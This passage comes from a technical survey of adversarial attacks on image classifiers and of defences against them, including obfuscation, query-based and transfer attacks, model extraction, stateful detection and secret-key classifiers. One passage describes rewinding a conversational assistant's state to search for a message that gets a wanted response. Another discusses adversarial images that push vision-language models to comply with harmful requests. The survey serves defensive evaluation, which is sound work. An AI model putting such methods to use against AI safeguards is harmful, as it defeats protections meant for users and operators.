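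Obfuscating anything of that size is out of reach. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, write that iO "remains far from practical". Many schemes start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. To turn this into iO, earlier schemes had to rerun the encryption algorithm for every bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces that step with matrix multiplications, which Suegami and colleagues estimate makes it at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The scheme is still impractical because decryption now takes up almost all of the running time.

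In June 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that some obfuscation schemes with cautious security settings would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. He compared the field to zero-knowledge proofs around 2010, which were also possible in theory but far too slow to use. Unchained reported on his post in *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

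PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to implement obfuscation, lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" among its goals for 2026 and marks the work as 10% complete. If the 64 bits refer to the length of the program's input, meeting that goal would still be far from enough for an image classifier, since one CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits.

*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) instead proposes a single obfuscated circuit that serves every application. The circuit works with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and with short proofs that a computation was done correctly. In principle, a network's weights could stay encrypted in such a system, and only the circuit would need obfuscating. Several components still lack a practical implementation, including one that evaluates a pseudorandom function on encoded data.

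These faster designs don't have the same security basis as the 2020 construction. Diamond iO depends partly on an assumption that Suegami and colleagues introduced. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), the main open question in the field is whether any form of iO can withstand quantum computers. They say all current candidates based on lattices, the usual source of quantum-resistant cryptography, rely on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken.

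### Functions that queries can reconstruct

Even a perfect and fast obfuscator couldn't hide a function that an attacker can reconstruct from its outputs. Barak and colleagues call such functions "trivially obfuscatable" because the owner can run the reconstruction algorithm and publish the result, which reveals nothing an attacker couldn't learn from queries.

The linear classifier from the first section is an example, since anyone can recover it completely from 3,073 queries to its scores. Its plain list of weights is therefore already a perfect virtual black box, but it offers no protection.

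Hiding the scores slows the reconstruction but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the attacker sees only labels and can choose any input values. They take one input from each class and repeatedly halve the line between them, keeping the half where the label changes. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. From that point, the attacker changes one input value slightly and uses halving again to measure how far a second value has to move to get back to the boundary. The two distances give the ratio between the two weights. Repeating this for every input value takes about 3,072 × 20 ≈ 61,000 queries and recovers all the weights up to a common scale, which doesn't affect the labels.

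A neural network with one hidden layer gives itself away too, if the attacker can see precise scores. In a common design, each hidden neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line:

score = c + sum over neurons of aⱼ × max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the score changes linearly until a neuron switches on or off, which produces a kink. The gradients on the two sides of the kink differ by exactly that neuron's weights wⱼ multiplied by aⱼ, with a plus or minus sign. The attacker can measure each gradient with 3,073 queries, one at the starting point and one for each input value. Measuring two gradients for each of the 200 neurons takes about 1.2 million queries, plus those needed to find the kinks and determine the signs.

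Deeper networks are harder to recover because the attacker has to work out the first layer before they can interpret what reaches the second, so small errors carry forward. Larger networks also have more neurons to separate. Rounded scores make the kinks harder to locate, and a program that outputs only labels reveals only the bends in the boundary between classes. None of this gives large networks a guarantee like that of encryption, and an attacker looking for adversarial examples doesn't need an exact copy. In the PDF experiments described earlier, a substitute trained on 100 labelled files was good enough.

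### Copying and rewinding

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can count queries, charge for them and block a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical images. It loses these controls when it hands over the program, however well the code is hidden. According to Unchained, Buterin wrote that obfuscation can't stop anyone from copying a program.

Obfuscated programs run slowly, but this is only a weak barrier to attack. Say a network normally classifies an image in a millisecond and an attack takes 10,000 queries, or ten seconds. If obfuscation made the network a million times slower, the attack would take nearly four months on one machine. But a legitimate user would wait about 17 minutes for each answer, and an attacker who could spread the queries over 1,000 copies would finish in under three hours.

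The owner can't enforce a query limit by building it into the obfuscated program. The program would have to store a count of the queries it had answered, and whoever controls the computer controls that memory. They can save the program's state before the first query, use up the limit, restore the saved state and start again. Encrypting the count doesn't help, because the attacker can put back the old encrypted value without reading it.

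Cryptographers call this rewinding. It adds nothing against a plain image classifier, which has no memory to restore. It matters much more for a system with memory, such as an assistant in the middle of a conversation. An attacker could save the assistant's state, try a billion messages from that point, and keep the one that produced the response they wanted. Repeated attempts might otherwise make the assistant more cautious, but restoring the saved state erases its memory of them. The attacker manipulates the system only through its inputs, so this works even if the code stays perfectly hidden.

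To prevent rewinding, the record has to be kept outside the attacker's control. A tamper-resistant chip could sign each input together with a number it never uses twice, while the obfuscated program rejects any input without a valid signature. A trusted server could also keep the record, and Buterin suggests using blockchains to track a program's state.

### Trusted hardware and scrambled weights

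Hardware can also hide the network itself. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, is a protected area of a processor that isolates its code and data even from the device's own operating system. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because the attacker never holds a complete program that they could feed into itself. The chip can also limit the number of queries, if it prevents the attacker from rewinding its query counter. The relevant Q is then the one for limited queries, and it may be higher.

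The protection depends on the chip's security, and these protected areas are too small and slow to run a large language model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a compromise that several research groups have proposed. The protected area handles the light steps and passes the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, which the attacker can watch. It scrambles the weights first and corrects the results when they come back.

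Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights well. But the protected area would then have to subtract the effect of those numbers, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Practical schemes therefore use changes that take less computation to undo. They may shuffle the columns of the weight matrix, multiply each column by a secret number, alter a few scattered entries or add a mask with a simple structure.

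These shortcuts leave patterns. Multiplying a column by 2, for example, turns the weights (3, −1, 2) into (6, −2, 4), which still point in the same direction. Developers often make a private model by training a public one further, so its columns still resemble the public model's, and an attacker can match them up. Zhou and colleagues used such patterns, along with a small amount of data labelled by the protected model, to extract copies from devices protected by earlier schemes. The copies performed much like the originals. The experiments measured the copies' accuracy and didn't test adversarial examples, but an accurate copy gives an attacker a usable gradient again.

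Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger scramble that mixes both rows and columns. On average, it reduced the accuracy of the stolen copies to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new scheme, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

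## Attacks that use only the model's outputs or another model

A perfectly obfuscated network still answers queries, so obfuscation can't protect inputs that are vulnerable to attacks using only those answers. An attacker who sees an ordinary image classifier's precise scores needs only a few hundred queries to find an adversarial example for nearly every image. Attackers who see only labels, or who work from another model, succeed less reliably.

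### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can still measure the gradient. They raise one input value by a small amount h, then lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses, which they calculate from the network's scores:

slope for one input ≈ (loss with the input raised by h − loss with it lowered by h) / 2h

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value, and a PGD attack with 100 steps takes 614,400. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, 100 steps take about 30 million queries.

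The only information PGD needs from the network is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate this gradient from the model's output scores. If the scores are precise enough and queries are unlimited, hiding the weights slows PGD but doesn't stop it.

Most query attacks use a rougher estimate. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual formula:

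estimated gradient = average over m random directions u of [(loss at x + μu − loss at x) / μ] × u

Here μ is a small step size. The estimate weights each direction by how much it raises the loss. With 50 directions, each estimate takes 51 queries, so 100 steps take 5,100.

The estimate is poor because 50 directions cover little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. On the linear classifier from the first section, a step along the estimated gradient would change the score about 13% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. An attack called Bandit makes better use of each query by assuming that the gradient changes little between steps and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

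### Random search

An attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradient. They try a change to the image, keep it if the loss moves the right way and discard it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known version, Square Attack. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and shifts the colour values inside it up or down by the full budget. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. Each step takes one query.

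The linear classifier shows why changing a whole patch saves queries. Suppose the attacker has to move the classifier's score by 0.5. They start by shifting every input up or down by 8/255 at random, then reverse the shifts one at a time and keep each reversal that helps. About half the reversals help, and each of these moves the score by 0.0006. The attacker therefore needs about 1,600 queries, fewer than the 6,144 needed for one two-sided gradient estimate.

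Now suppose the weights come in patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and all the weights for a given colour within a patch have the same sign. Each helpful reversal of a whole patch moves the score by 0.01, and about 100 queries are enough. Real attackers don't know where such patches are, so they have to try different positions and sizes. But image networks do respond to local patterns, which is why Square Attack uses square changes.

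Larger changes in the score are also easier to detect after rounding. If the classifier rounded its scores to three decimal places, the 0.0003 change from shifting one input by the full budget would usually disappear, but the change from reversing a patch would still be visible.

Square Attack never uses gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the previous best L∞ attack. They also reported that it sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard tests, which is a sign that those attacks were weak.

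Javeri and colleagues provide a recent comparison. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on an undefended ResNet-18, a standard image network, with at most 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (2019) | L∞ | 98.0% | 186 |
| Sign (2020) | L∞ | 99.0% | 230 |
| Square (2019) | L∞ | 99.4% | 112 |
| Bandit (2019) | L2 | 82.7% | 546 |
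| Square (2019) | L2 | 87.8% | 466 |

On ImageNet, the L∞ version of Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images against a ResNet-50, with an average of 134 queries, and on 97.9% against a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The tests allowed larger perturbations than usual, with an L∞ limit of 12.75/255 instead of the more common 8/255, and an L2 limit on CIFAR-10 of 1.0 instead of 0.5. But at this L∞ limit, Q for an ordinary network is close to zero, so obfuscating its code could protect almost nothing.

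### Working from labels alone

A program that outputs only the top label gives an attacker less information. Most small changes to an image don't affect the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them unless the image is already close to the boundary between two classes.

Label-only attacks therefore begin at the boundary. The attacker takes a picture that the network assigns to another class and uses the halving method from the previous section to find a misclassified image at the boundary. This image is usually still too far from the original, so the attacker takes small random steps from it and notes which ones change the label. Averaging the steps, after reversing those that land on one side of the boundary, gives a rough direction at right angles to it. The attacker uses this direction to move along the boundary towards the original, and repeats the process until the image is within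 the budget.

Labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. For the linear classifier, a direction estimated from 1,000 labels is about 41% as effective as the true gradient, compared with 50% for one estimated from 1,000 scores. An attack that sees only labels needs more queries mostly because it has to reach the boundary and return to it after each move. In a deep network the boundary also curves, so each estimate is useful only over a short distance.

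SignFlip, another label-only attack, starts with a large change that already fools the network. It gradually shrinks the change and reverses parts of it at random, keeping the versions that the network still misclassifies. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared it with Square Attack on 5,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255, with at most 1,000 queries per image. They report success rates of 79% for Square Attack and no more than 40% for SignFlip against an ordinary ResNet-50.

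Hiding the scores seems to help at that query limit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain against an attacker who could run the program millions of times.

### Borrowing another model

A transfer attack may need no queries to the target, because the attacker can download a substitute model instead of training one on the target's outputs. The attack works when the two models make similar mistakes.

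Djilani and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks against the same ResNet-50. Their substitute was a wider network from the same family. A version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next succeeded on 58% of images. The strongest attack, LGV, succeeded on 90%. In LGV, the attacker trains the substitute further with large updates, saves 40 versions along the way, and attacks all of them to avoid fitting the adversarial example too closely to one network.

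The attacker had an advantage because the two networks were closely related and both trained on ImageNet. Still, keeping the target secret in that setting protected only one image in ten from an attacker who had never queried it.

Attacks built on one model don't always transfer well to another. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary substitute model with an adversarially trained one, the attacks' success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The success rate of one attack, GHOST, fell from 49% to 18%.

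Attacks also transfer unreliably between large vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Researchers have found that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests rarely work on another unless the two are closely related. Making a model give a particular kind of answer is harder than making a classifier give any wrong one, so these failures don't contradict the high transfer rates for classifiers. But they mean that a successful attack on a public model isn't evidence that the same input will work on a private one.

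### Hiding a network or changing its function

*RobustBlack* mainly tested whether these attacks still work on networks with stronger defences. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained network of the same design. Nine were transfer attacks, two used only queries, and two combined queries with substitutes.

The paper reports that Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% on the ordinary network to 16.06% on the adversarially trained one. The 79.04% is slightly doubtful because the paper also gives 79% for Square Attack at a budget of 16/255 with twice as many queries, apparently against the adversarially trained network, and the two results may have been mixed up. The other attacks weakened even more. LGV fell from 90% to under 3%. TREMBA, which trains an image generator on substitutes and then uses queries to steer it, fell from 89.6%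 to 3.6%, and quadrupling its search budget raised that only to 5.2%.

In these results, adversarial training protected more images than keeping the weights secret. Square Attack fooled an ordinary network with secret weights on 79% of images, and LGV fooled it on 90%. AutoAttack, which combines white-box and query attacks, fooled the adversarially trained network on 44% of images with full access to its weights.

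With the robust network hidden as well, Square Attack succeeded on 16% of images, compared with 44% for AutoAttack with the network visible. This 28-point gap is better evidence for limiting queries than for hiding code, because Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries. Someone with an obfuscated copy that outputs precise scores could make enough queries to estimate every gradient that PGD needs. If each query took a millisecond, 100 steps on an ImageNet image would take a little over eight hours.

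An attacker who knows or guesses how the target was trained can also choose a better substitute. An attack called BASES searches for the best way to combine several substitutes, using the target's answers as feedback. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the study, it succeeded on 1.3% of images when all its substitutes were ordinary networks. Adding adversarially trained substitutes raised this to 12.6%, above Square Attack's 8.7%.

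One defence combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It did slightly better than Swin-L against AutoAttack but worse against transfer attacks from an ordinary substitute model, probably because its ordinary network shared the substitute's weaknesses. The success rates of one such transfer attack were both low, at 2.7% of images against the combination and 0.9% against Swin-L.

### What a remote service can count and compare

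Query limits, which only a remote service can enforce, would stop some of these attacks but not others. At one millisecond per query, someone with a local copy could finish the 614,400-query attack in about ten minutes. A customer limited to 1,000 queries a day would need 20 months. The same limit would do little against Square Attack, which needs only about 100 queries for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

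The service can also look for suspicious patterns in queries. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed stateful detection, in which the service stores each customer's recent queries and flags an account whose new images are too similar to earlier ones. A score-based attack produces this pattern. If every query stays within 8 brightness steps of the same original, no two queries can differ by more than 16 steps at any pixel, while two unrelated photographs almost always differ by much more at some pixels.

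Attackers can evade stateful detection by spreading their queries over many accounts, or by cropping and rotating the images so that they look less alike. Later attacks got past several of these detectors by first testing which queries were rejected, then making the real queries different enough from each other to avoid detection. Stateful detection still makes an attack harder, but it doesn't reliably protect even a remote service.

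### Queries on encrypted images

To protect their customers' privacy, some services give up the ability to compare queries. The customer encrypts an image, the server runs the network on it without decrypting it, and the customer decrypts the scores, so the customer still sees the network's answers.

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, attacked networks that run on encrypted data. Encrypted computation requires changes to the network, such as rounding its numbers and replacing its usual activation function with squaring. These changes didn't prevent query attacks. With about 100 queries per CIFAR-10 image, Square Attack succeeded on 85.6% of images and an attack designed for these networks succeeded on 94.4%.

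The new attack adjusts broad patterns of light and dark first, then finer detail. Its changes had an average L2 size of 3.6. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about seven times the common limit of 0.5, so the success rates aren't comparable with those from stricter tests. Each query takes roughly 1,000 times as long as on an ordinary network, but with only 100 queries, the delay is a weak obstacle.

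The server can't see the images, so it can't use stateful detection or any other defence that examines the input. Xue and colleagues instead had it add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. An attacker decides whether to keep a change by comparing two scores, and noise can reverse the result. If the true difference is 0.05, the attacker makes the wrong decision about 36% of the time. When noise was also added during training, attacks using about 200 queries per image failed on 63% of CIFAR-10 images.

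An attacker can remove most of this protection by repeating each query and averaging the answers. The average of 100 answers has a tenth of the noise, so the attacker would almost never misjudge the same difference. But the attack would take 100 times as many queries, so the noise protects the model mainly when something else limits the number of queries.

### Scores designed to mislead

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help an attacker if the scores are wrong in the same way every time. Javeri and colleagues used this idea in the Gradient Confusion Defense, which they introduced in a 2026 paper. The defence leaves the network unchanged but alters the probabilities the network returns, without ever changing the winning label. For each image, it looks for nearby probabilities whose gradient points away from the true gradient, so an attacker who follows them goes in the wrong direction.

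When attacks were limited to 1,000 queries, the defence cut the success rate of the L∞ Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%, and that of the L2 version from 87.8% to 4.2%. On the ImageNet vision transformer, the L∞ version fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. The defence didn't change the labels the model gave unaltered images, so its accuracy on them stayed the same, but users got less reliable probabilities. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the changes to the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image, about twice the total for most of the other defences in the comparison.

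The explanation for these gains is incomplete. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small random steps, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the angle between the true and the displayed gradient divided by 180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged between 25° and 28°, which gives an error rate of about 15%. An attacker who decides correctly 85% of the time should still make progress, and a gradient step that is off by 27° achieves 89% of what an exact one would. These angles seem too small to explain the drop from 99.4% to 30.7%. The altered scores may also jump irregularly between similar images, which would make them hard for an attacker to use.

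The paper tests two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer, and neither did better than ordinary Square Attack. One averages the outputs from ten repeats of the same query, which can't help against a defence that returns the same output each time. The other reverses the direction of the search when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.1% of images, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack. An attack that learns how the defence distorts the scores would be a harder test.

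Javeri and colleagues also didn't test attacks with more than 1,000 queries, transfer attacks or label-only attacks. The defence can't directly affect transfer attacks, which don't need the target's scores, or label-only attacks, which use labels that the defence deliberately preserves. At best, it leaves an attacker who sees scores no better off than one who sees only labels, which a service could achieve more simply by not returning scores.

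## Classifiers with a secret key

Obfuscation hides the code of a function but leaves the function unchanged. A secret key changes the function itself. The defender picks a secret value K, uses it to transform every training image, and trains a classifier f on the results. An image x then gets the label

label = f(t(x, K))

where t is the transformation. A different key would give a different classifier, which might have different adversarial examples. The attacker may know everything except K, including how t works and, in some designs, all the weights of f.

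Defenders hope someone without the key can't work out which small changes will fool the classifier. Whether this works depends largely on whether the attacker can send images to the classifier and see the labels it gives under the real key. Several of the best-known designs assume the attacker can't do this.

### A shuffled linear classifier

Suppose the owner of the linear classifier from the first section puts its 3,072 inputs in a secret order before multiplying them by the weights, then publishes the weights. The attacker knows every weight but not which pixel value it applies to. If they guess an order at random, about half of their shifts go the wrong way. The score then typically moves by about 0.017 instead of 0.96, which is no more than random noise would move it.

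The key stops only an attacker who relies on the published weights, and two other attackers don't need it. One can query the classifier's scores and use 3,073 queries to recover the weight for each pixel value in its correct position. The other has the training images and trains a new linear classifier on them without shuffling the pixels. The order of the inputs doesn't affect what a linear classifier can learn, so the new weights will resemble the owner's and be in the correct order.

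### What the attacker may ask

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed shuffling an image's pixels in a secret order before a neural network classifies it. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle, under which everything about a system may be public except the key. Their attacker knows the network's design and training data, and can query it for the label of any image. They assumed that this attacker couldn't train a "bypass" to stand in for the secret step. They reported that the shuffle worked on handwritten digits and clothing pictures, but they tested it with two gradient attacks, neither of which uses queries.

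In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) instead assume an attacker who has the weights but never sees an output produced with the real key. In the attacks the paper calls "black-box", the attacker queries the network with a guessed key K′. The attacker therefore sees outputs of f(t(x, K′)), which is not the function the defender uses. A low success rate in such a test puts no useful limit on Q, the share of inputs safe from efficient attackers with query access.

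It is also hard to see how a defender would enforce this restriction. One of the paper's suggested uses is a self-driving car that stores the key, but anyone who can put a picture in front of the car can watch how it reacts. In the other use, customers of an online service supply the key with each image, so every customer has to be trustworthy.

### Shuffling within blocks

Shuffling a whole image destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. When AprilPyone and Kiya applied the 2018 shuffle to larger datasets, accuracy on unaltered images was only 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet. They then divided each image into small blocks and shuffled the values inside every block in the same secret order. A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 48 colour values, which gives 48! possible keys, or about 10⁶¹, by the formula in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*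 (2020).

The block version classified 91.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.45% for an undefended network. PGD with guessed keys and a budget of 8/255 fooled it on 3.3% of the images it had classified correctly. A related scheme, which encrypted half of the values in each block, had 91.48% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 46.44% for a fast form of adversarial training.

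The number of possible keys was a poor guide to security. A third scheme inverted the brightness of half the values in each block. A 2 × 2 block has 12 values, and there are only 924 ways to choose half of them, so anyone with the weights could try all 924 keys on some labelled images and keep the one that gave the best accuracy. A 16 × 16 block allows more than 10²²⁹ keys, yet PGD with a guessed key fooled that version on 98.98% of images.

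### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues use a much more complicated transformation in LINAC. Like the weight-space classifiers described earlier, it fits a small network to each image:

1. A random number generator, started from the 64-bit key, sets the initial weights of a small network with five hidden layers of 256 units.
2. The small network learns to output the colour of a pixel when given its coordinates. It gets 320 training updates, each on 32 pixels, in an order that also depends on the key.
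3. LINAC feeds in the coordinates of each pixel again and records the 256 values in the small network's middle layer.
4. The classifier receives these 256 values for each pixel in place of the three colour values.

The encoding loses some detail because training stops early. A classifier trained on encoded CIFAR-10 images reached 93.08% accuracy. Rusu and colleagues also trained the small network for ten times as long and used its final output, which is almost a copy of the image. Accuracy rose to 96.91%, but the classifier was no longer robust. Encoding an image takes about as much computation as classifying it with the large network they used.

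As in block shuffling, the attacker has the weights and the algorithm, but neither the key nor any output produced with it. Nobody can try all 2⁶⁴ keys, so Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random ones, testing each on 100 images. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%. Wrong keys produce gibberish in ordinary encryption, but here they left average accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance, so part of what the classifier had learned didn't depend on the key.

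They then made adversarial examples on other networks and tested them on the real classifier. Some of these networks used LINAC with guessed keys, and others used a modified LINAC that reconstructed the image, which made the gradient easier to approximate. In the table, an image counts as safe only if it survived all four types of attack they ran on each network.

| Network used to build the attack | Robust accuracy, L∞ (8/255) | Robust accuracy, L2 (0.5) |
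|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| Ten LINAC networks with guessed keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Network adversarially trained for L∞ | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Ten networks using reconstructed images | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 networks together | 37.04% | 68.41% |

An attacker who sees no outputs wouldn't know which of the four adversarial examples to use, but one with query access could try all four. The network adversarially trained for L2 is publicly available, so four queries per image are enough to reduce LINAC's accuracy to 39.20% in L∞, and Q can't be higher than that. In the 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with nothing hidden from the attacker.

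### Replacing the keyed step

Rusu and colleagues also built the bypass that the 2018 paper had assumed to be impossible. They call the method Parametric Bypass Approximation. The attacker removes the keyed step and puts a small trainable layer in its place. They freeze the published weights behind it and train only the new layer, on ordinary labelled images, until the whole network classifies them correctly:

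choose the layer h that minimises the average loss of f(h(x)) over the training images

The attacker never has to compute t(x, K), and so doesn't need the key. The backward-pass approximation described earlier does need the key, because it still has to compute t(x, K) in the forward pass.

For LINAC, h was a single convolutional layer with about 7,000 adjustable numbers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. With this layer in front, the network classified 95.35% of unaltered test images correctly, more than the 93.08% it achieved with the real encoding. PGD then reduced the bypass network's robust accuracy to 0%.

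The adversarial examples worked less well on the real classifier. Its robust accuracy against PGD was 44.05% in L∞. Counting only images it classified correctly under every attack built on the bypass, robust accuracy was 35.32% in L∞ and 61.23% in L2. These last two figures are the lowest that Rusu and colleagues reported for a single strategy. An attacker who added the examples from the other 23 networks would probably do better, since the two groups of attacks may fail on different images.

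AutoAttack did much worse than PGD here, leaving accuracy at 68.34% in L∞. It stops changing an image once the image fools the network under attack, so its examples often only just cross that network's decision boundary. That is probably why fewer of them fooled the real classifier.

Block shuffling had no such protection. A linear layer can reproduce any shuffle exactly, and for a block of 48 values it needs only 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. The attacker doesn't have to search through 10⁶¹ keys, because a partly correct layer classifies some images correctly and training can improve it step by step. With encryption, a nearly correct guess doesn't reveal that it is close. Attacks built on the bypass reduced the robust accuracy of block shuffling to 0% in both norms, whereas transfer attacks from other networks had only reduced it to 69% in L2.

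### What was behind the key

LINAC's classifier was not robust without the keyed encoding. Rusu and colleagues had trained it only on encoded images, but with one small layer added in front, it also classified ordinary images well. Under attack, however, it misclassified all of them. The researchers conclude that the keyed encoding accounts for most of LINAC's apparent robustness.

The bypass network computes a different function from LINAC, so its 0% doesn't prove that every image has an adversarial example under the real key. For LINAC itself, E (the share of inputs safe from any attacker) is at most 35.32% in L∞. The images that survived may have no adversarial example within the budget, perhaps because the encoding discards small changes, or they may have examples that these attacks missed. Rusu and colleagues plotted the class boundaries around five test images. The real classifier's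 boundaries looked more jagged than the bypass network's, which could explain why attacks on one often failed on the other.

There is no such doubt about block shuffling, because the attacks succeeded against the real, keyed classifier on every image. E is therefore zero, and the key only delayed the attacker.

### Hiding more of the network

The bypass works because the attacker has the weights that follow the keyed step. MaungMaung and Kiya, who invented block shuffling, accepted that adaptive attacks could defeat their earlier design. With Isao Echizen, they proposed a defence that hides more of the network in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023). It starts from a public network and retrains only the first layer, which processes the image in patches, and the last layer, which chooses the class. Both layers stay secret, along with the key. The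 defence can hold several pairs of secret layers and choose one pair at random for each image.

This makes the key easier to replace, one of the two conditions Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. Changing the key of a LINAC classifier requires retraining the whole network, while here it takes one pass through the training data for two layers.

On ImageNet, the defended network classified 71.98% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 80.15% for the public network. Its robust accuracy was 64.74% against L∞ attacks made by running AutoAttack on the public network, and 70.65% when the attacker instead trained their own secret layers with a guessed key. In a separate test against the version with five pairs of layers, attacks that averaged over five pairs made by the attacker succeeded on 14.77% of images.

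These results are weaker than they look. All of them come from AutoAttack, whose examples had transferred poorly in the tests on LINAC. The shuffle also adds little in principle. It rearranges values within patches of 7 × 7 pixels, and the first layer multiplies the values in those same patches by its weights. Rearranging the weights in the same way would cancel the shuffle and restore the original network, with all its adversarial examples. Any robustness must therefore come from how retraining changed the layers, which an attacker can study by querying the retrained network. MaungMaung and colleagues describe a service that answers queries, including some from attackers, but their attacks never query it. They also call for further adaptive tests.

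### Designs that allow queries

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) allowed attackers to query the model and tried to prove their defence secure. Their system uses a large number M of classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question. For each classifier, secret coin tosses assign every class to "yes" or "no", so one classifier might have to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class thus gets a secret codeword of M answers. The system compares the M answers for an image with the codewords and outputs the class whose codeword is closest. It declines to answer if the closest codeword differs in at least a fraction r of places.

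With 1,000 classifiers and r = 5%, two codewords differ in about 500 places. The answers for a correctly classified image differ from its codeword in at most 50 places, and the attacker has to bring them within 50 places of another codeword. The attacker must change about 400 answers or more while seeing only the final label and not knowing what question any of the classifiers is answering.

The proof works by reduction. If an attack on the whole system succeeds with probability ε, the attacker could also fool a single random classifier, without querying it, and would fail at a rate of less than

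2 × (r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M))

This comes to about 14% for an attack that succeeds half the time on the system above. So no such attack exists if every change within the budget fails on more than 14% of the random classifiers that separate the two classes.

That condition is an assumption, and Shi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it failed for changes that turned cats, deer and dogs into frogs. The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answers, so it doesn't apply to Square Attack or the label-only attacks in the previous section, which choose each query based on earlier answers. Shi and colleagues did test one attack with several rounds of queries, but it was weak because it combined a two-layer substitute network with the one-step gradient attack.

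Some later designs combine keyed networks with a new random choice for each query. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) uses four vision transformers, each with its own key. Choosing among their outputs at random protected better against Square Attack than using all four every time. An attacker with all four keys did about equally well against both versions, and an attacker with only one key failed. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) develops the same idea. But random selection works like the noisy scores in the previous section, so averaging repeated queries could remove much of the effect.

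### An optical key

The optical processor in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* has a physical key. Light passes through a material that scatters it, and the scattering multiplies the signal by a large random matrix that nobody has written down. The network first reduces its internal signal to ones and zeros, the only input the device accepts.

An attacker with direct access to the device can estimate the matrix. According to the paper, recovering a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs takes 72 minutes at a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours at 8%. The network in the white-box tests used a much smaller matrix, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By the paper's scaling rule, an attacker could recover that one with 8% error in about three minutes. The owner can respond by changing the wavelength of the light, which produces a new matrix,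 and retraining only the layers that classify the result.

In the white-box tests, the optical step raised accuracy under attack by 20 to 40 percentage points. The attackers tried to get around it by replacing the unknown matrix with another random one or by sending an error signal straight past the device. They had access to the layers behind the device but did not train a replacement, whereas Rusu and colleagues later did so for LINAC.

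The query tests are more informative, although they used a simulation of the device. The strongest attack, with up to 15,000 queries per image and a budget of 8/256, fooled an undefended network on every image the network had classified correctly. It fooled the defended network on 70% of such images on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100, so Q is at most 30% and 24% of those images. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the reduction to ones and zeros lowered the attack's success rate by about 20 points, while the random matrix made almost no difference. Together they lowered it by about 40 points in that test. The attack never used the matrix, so the defended network would have resisted it equally well if the matrix had been published.

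### Encrypted inputs

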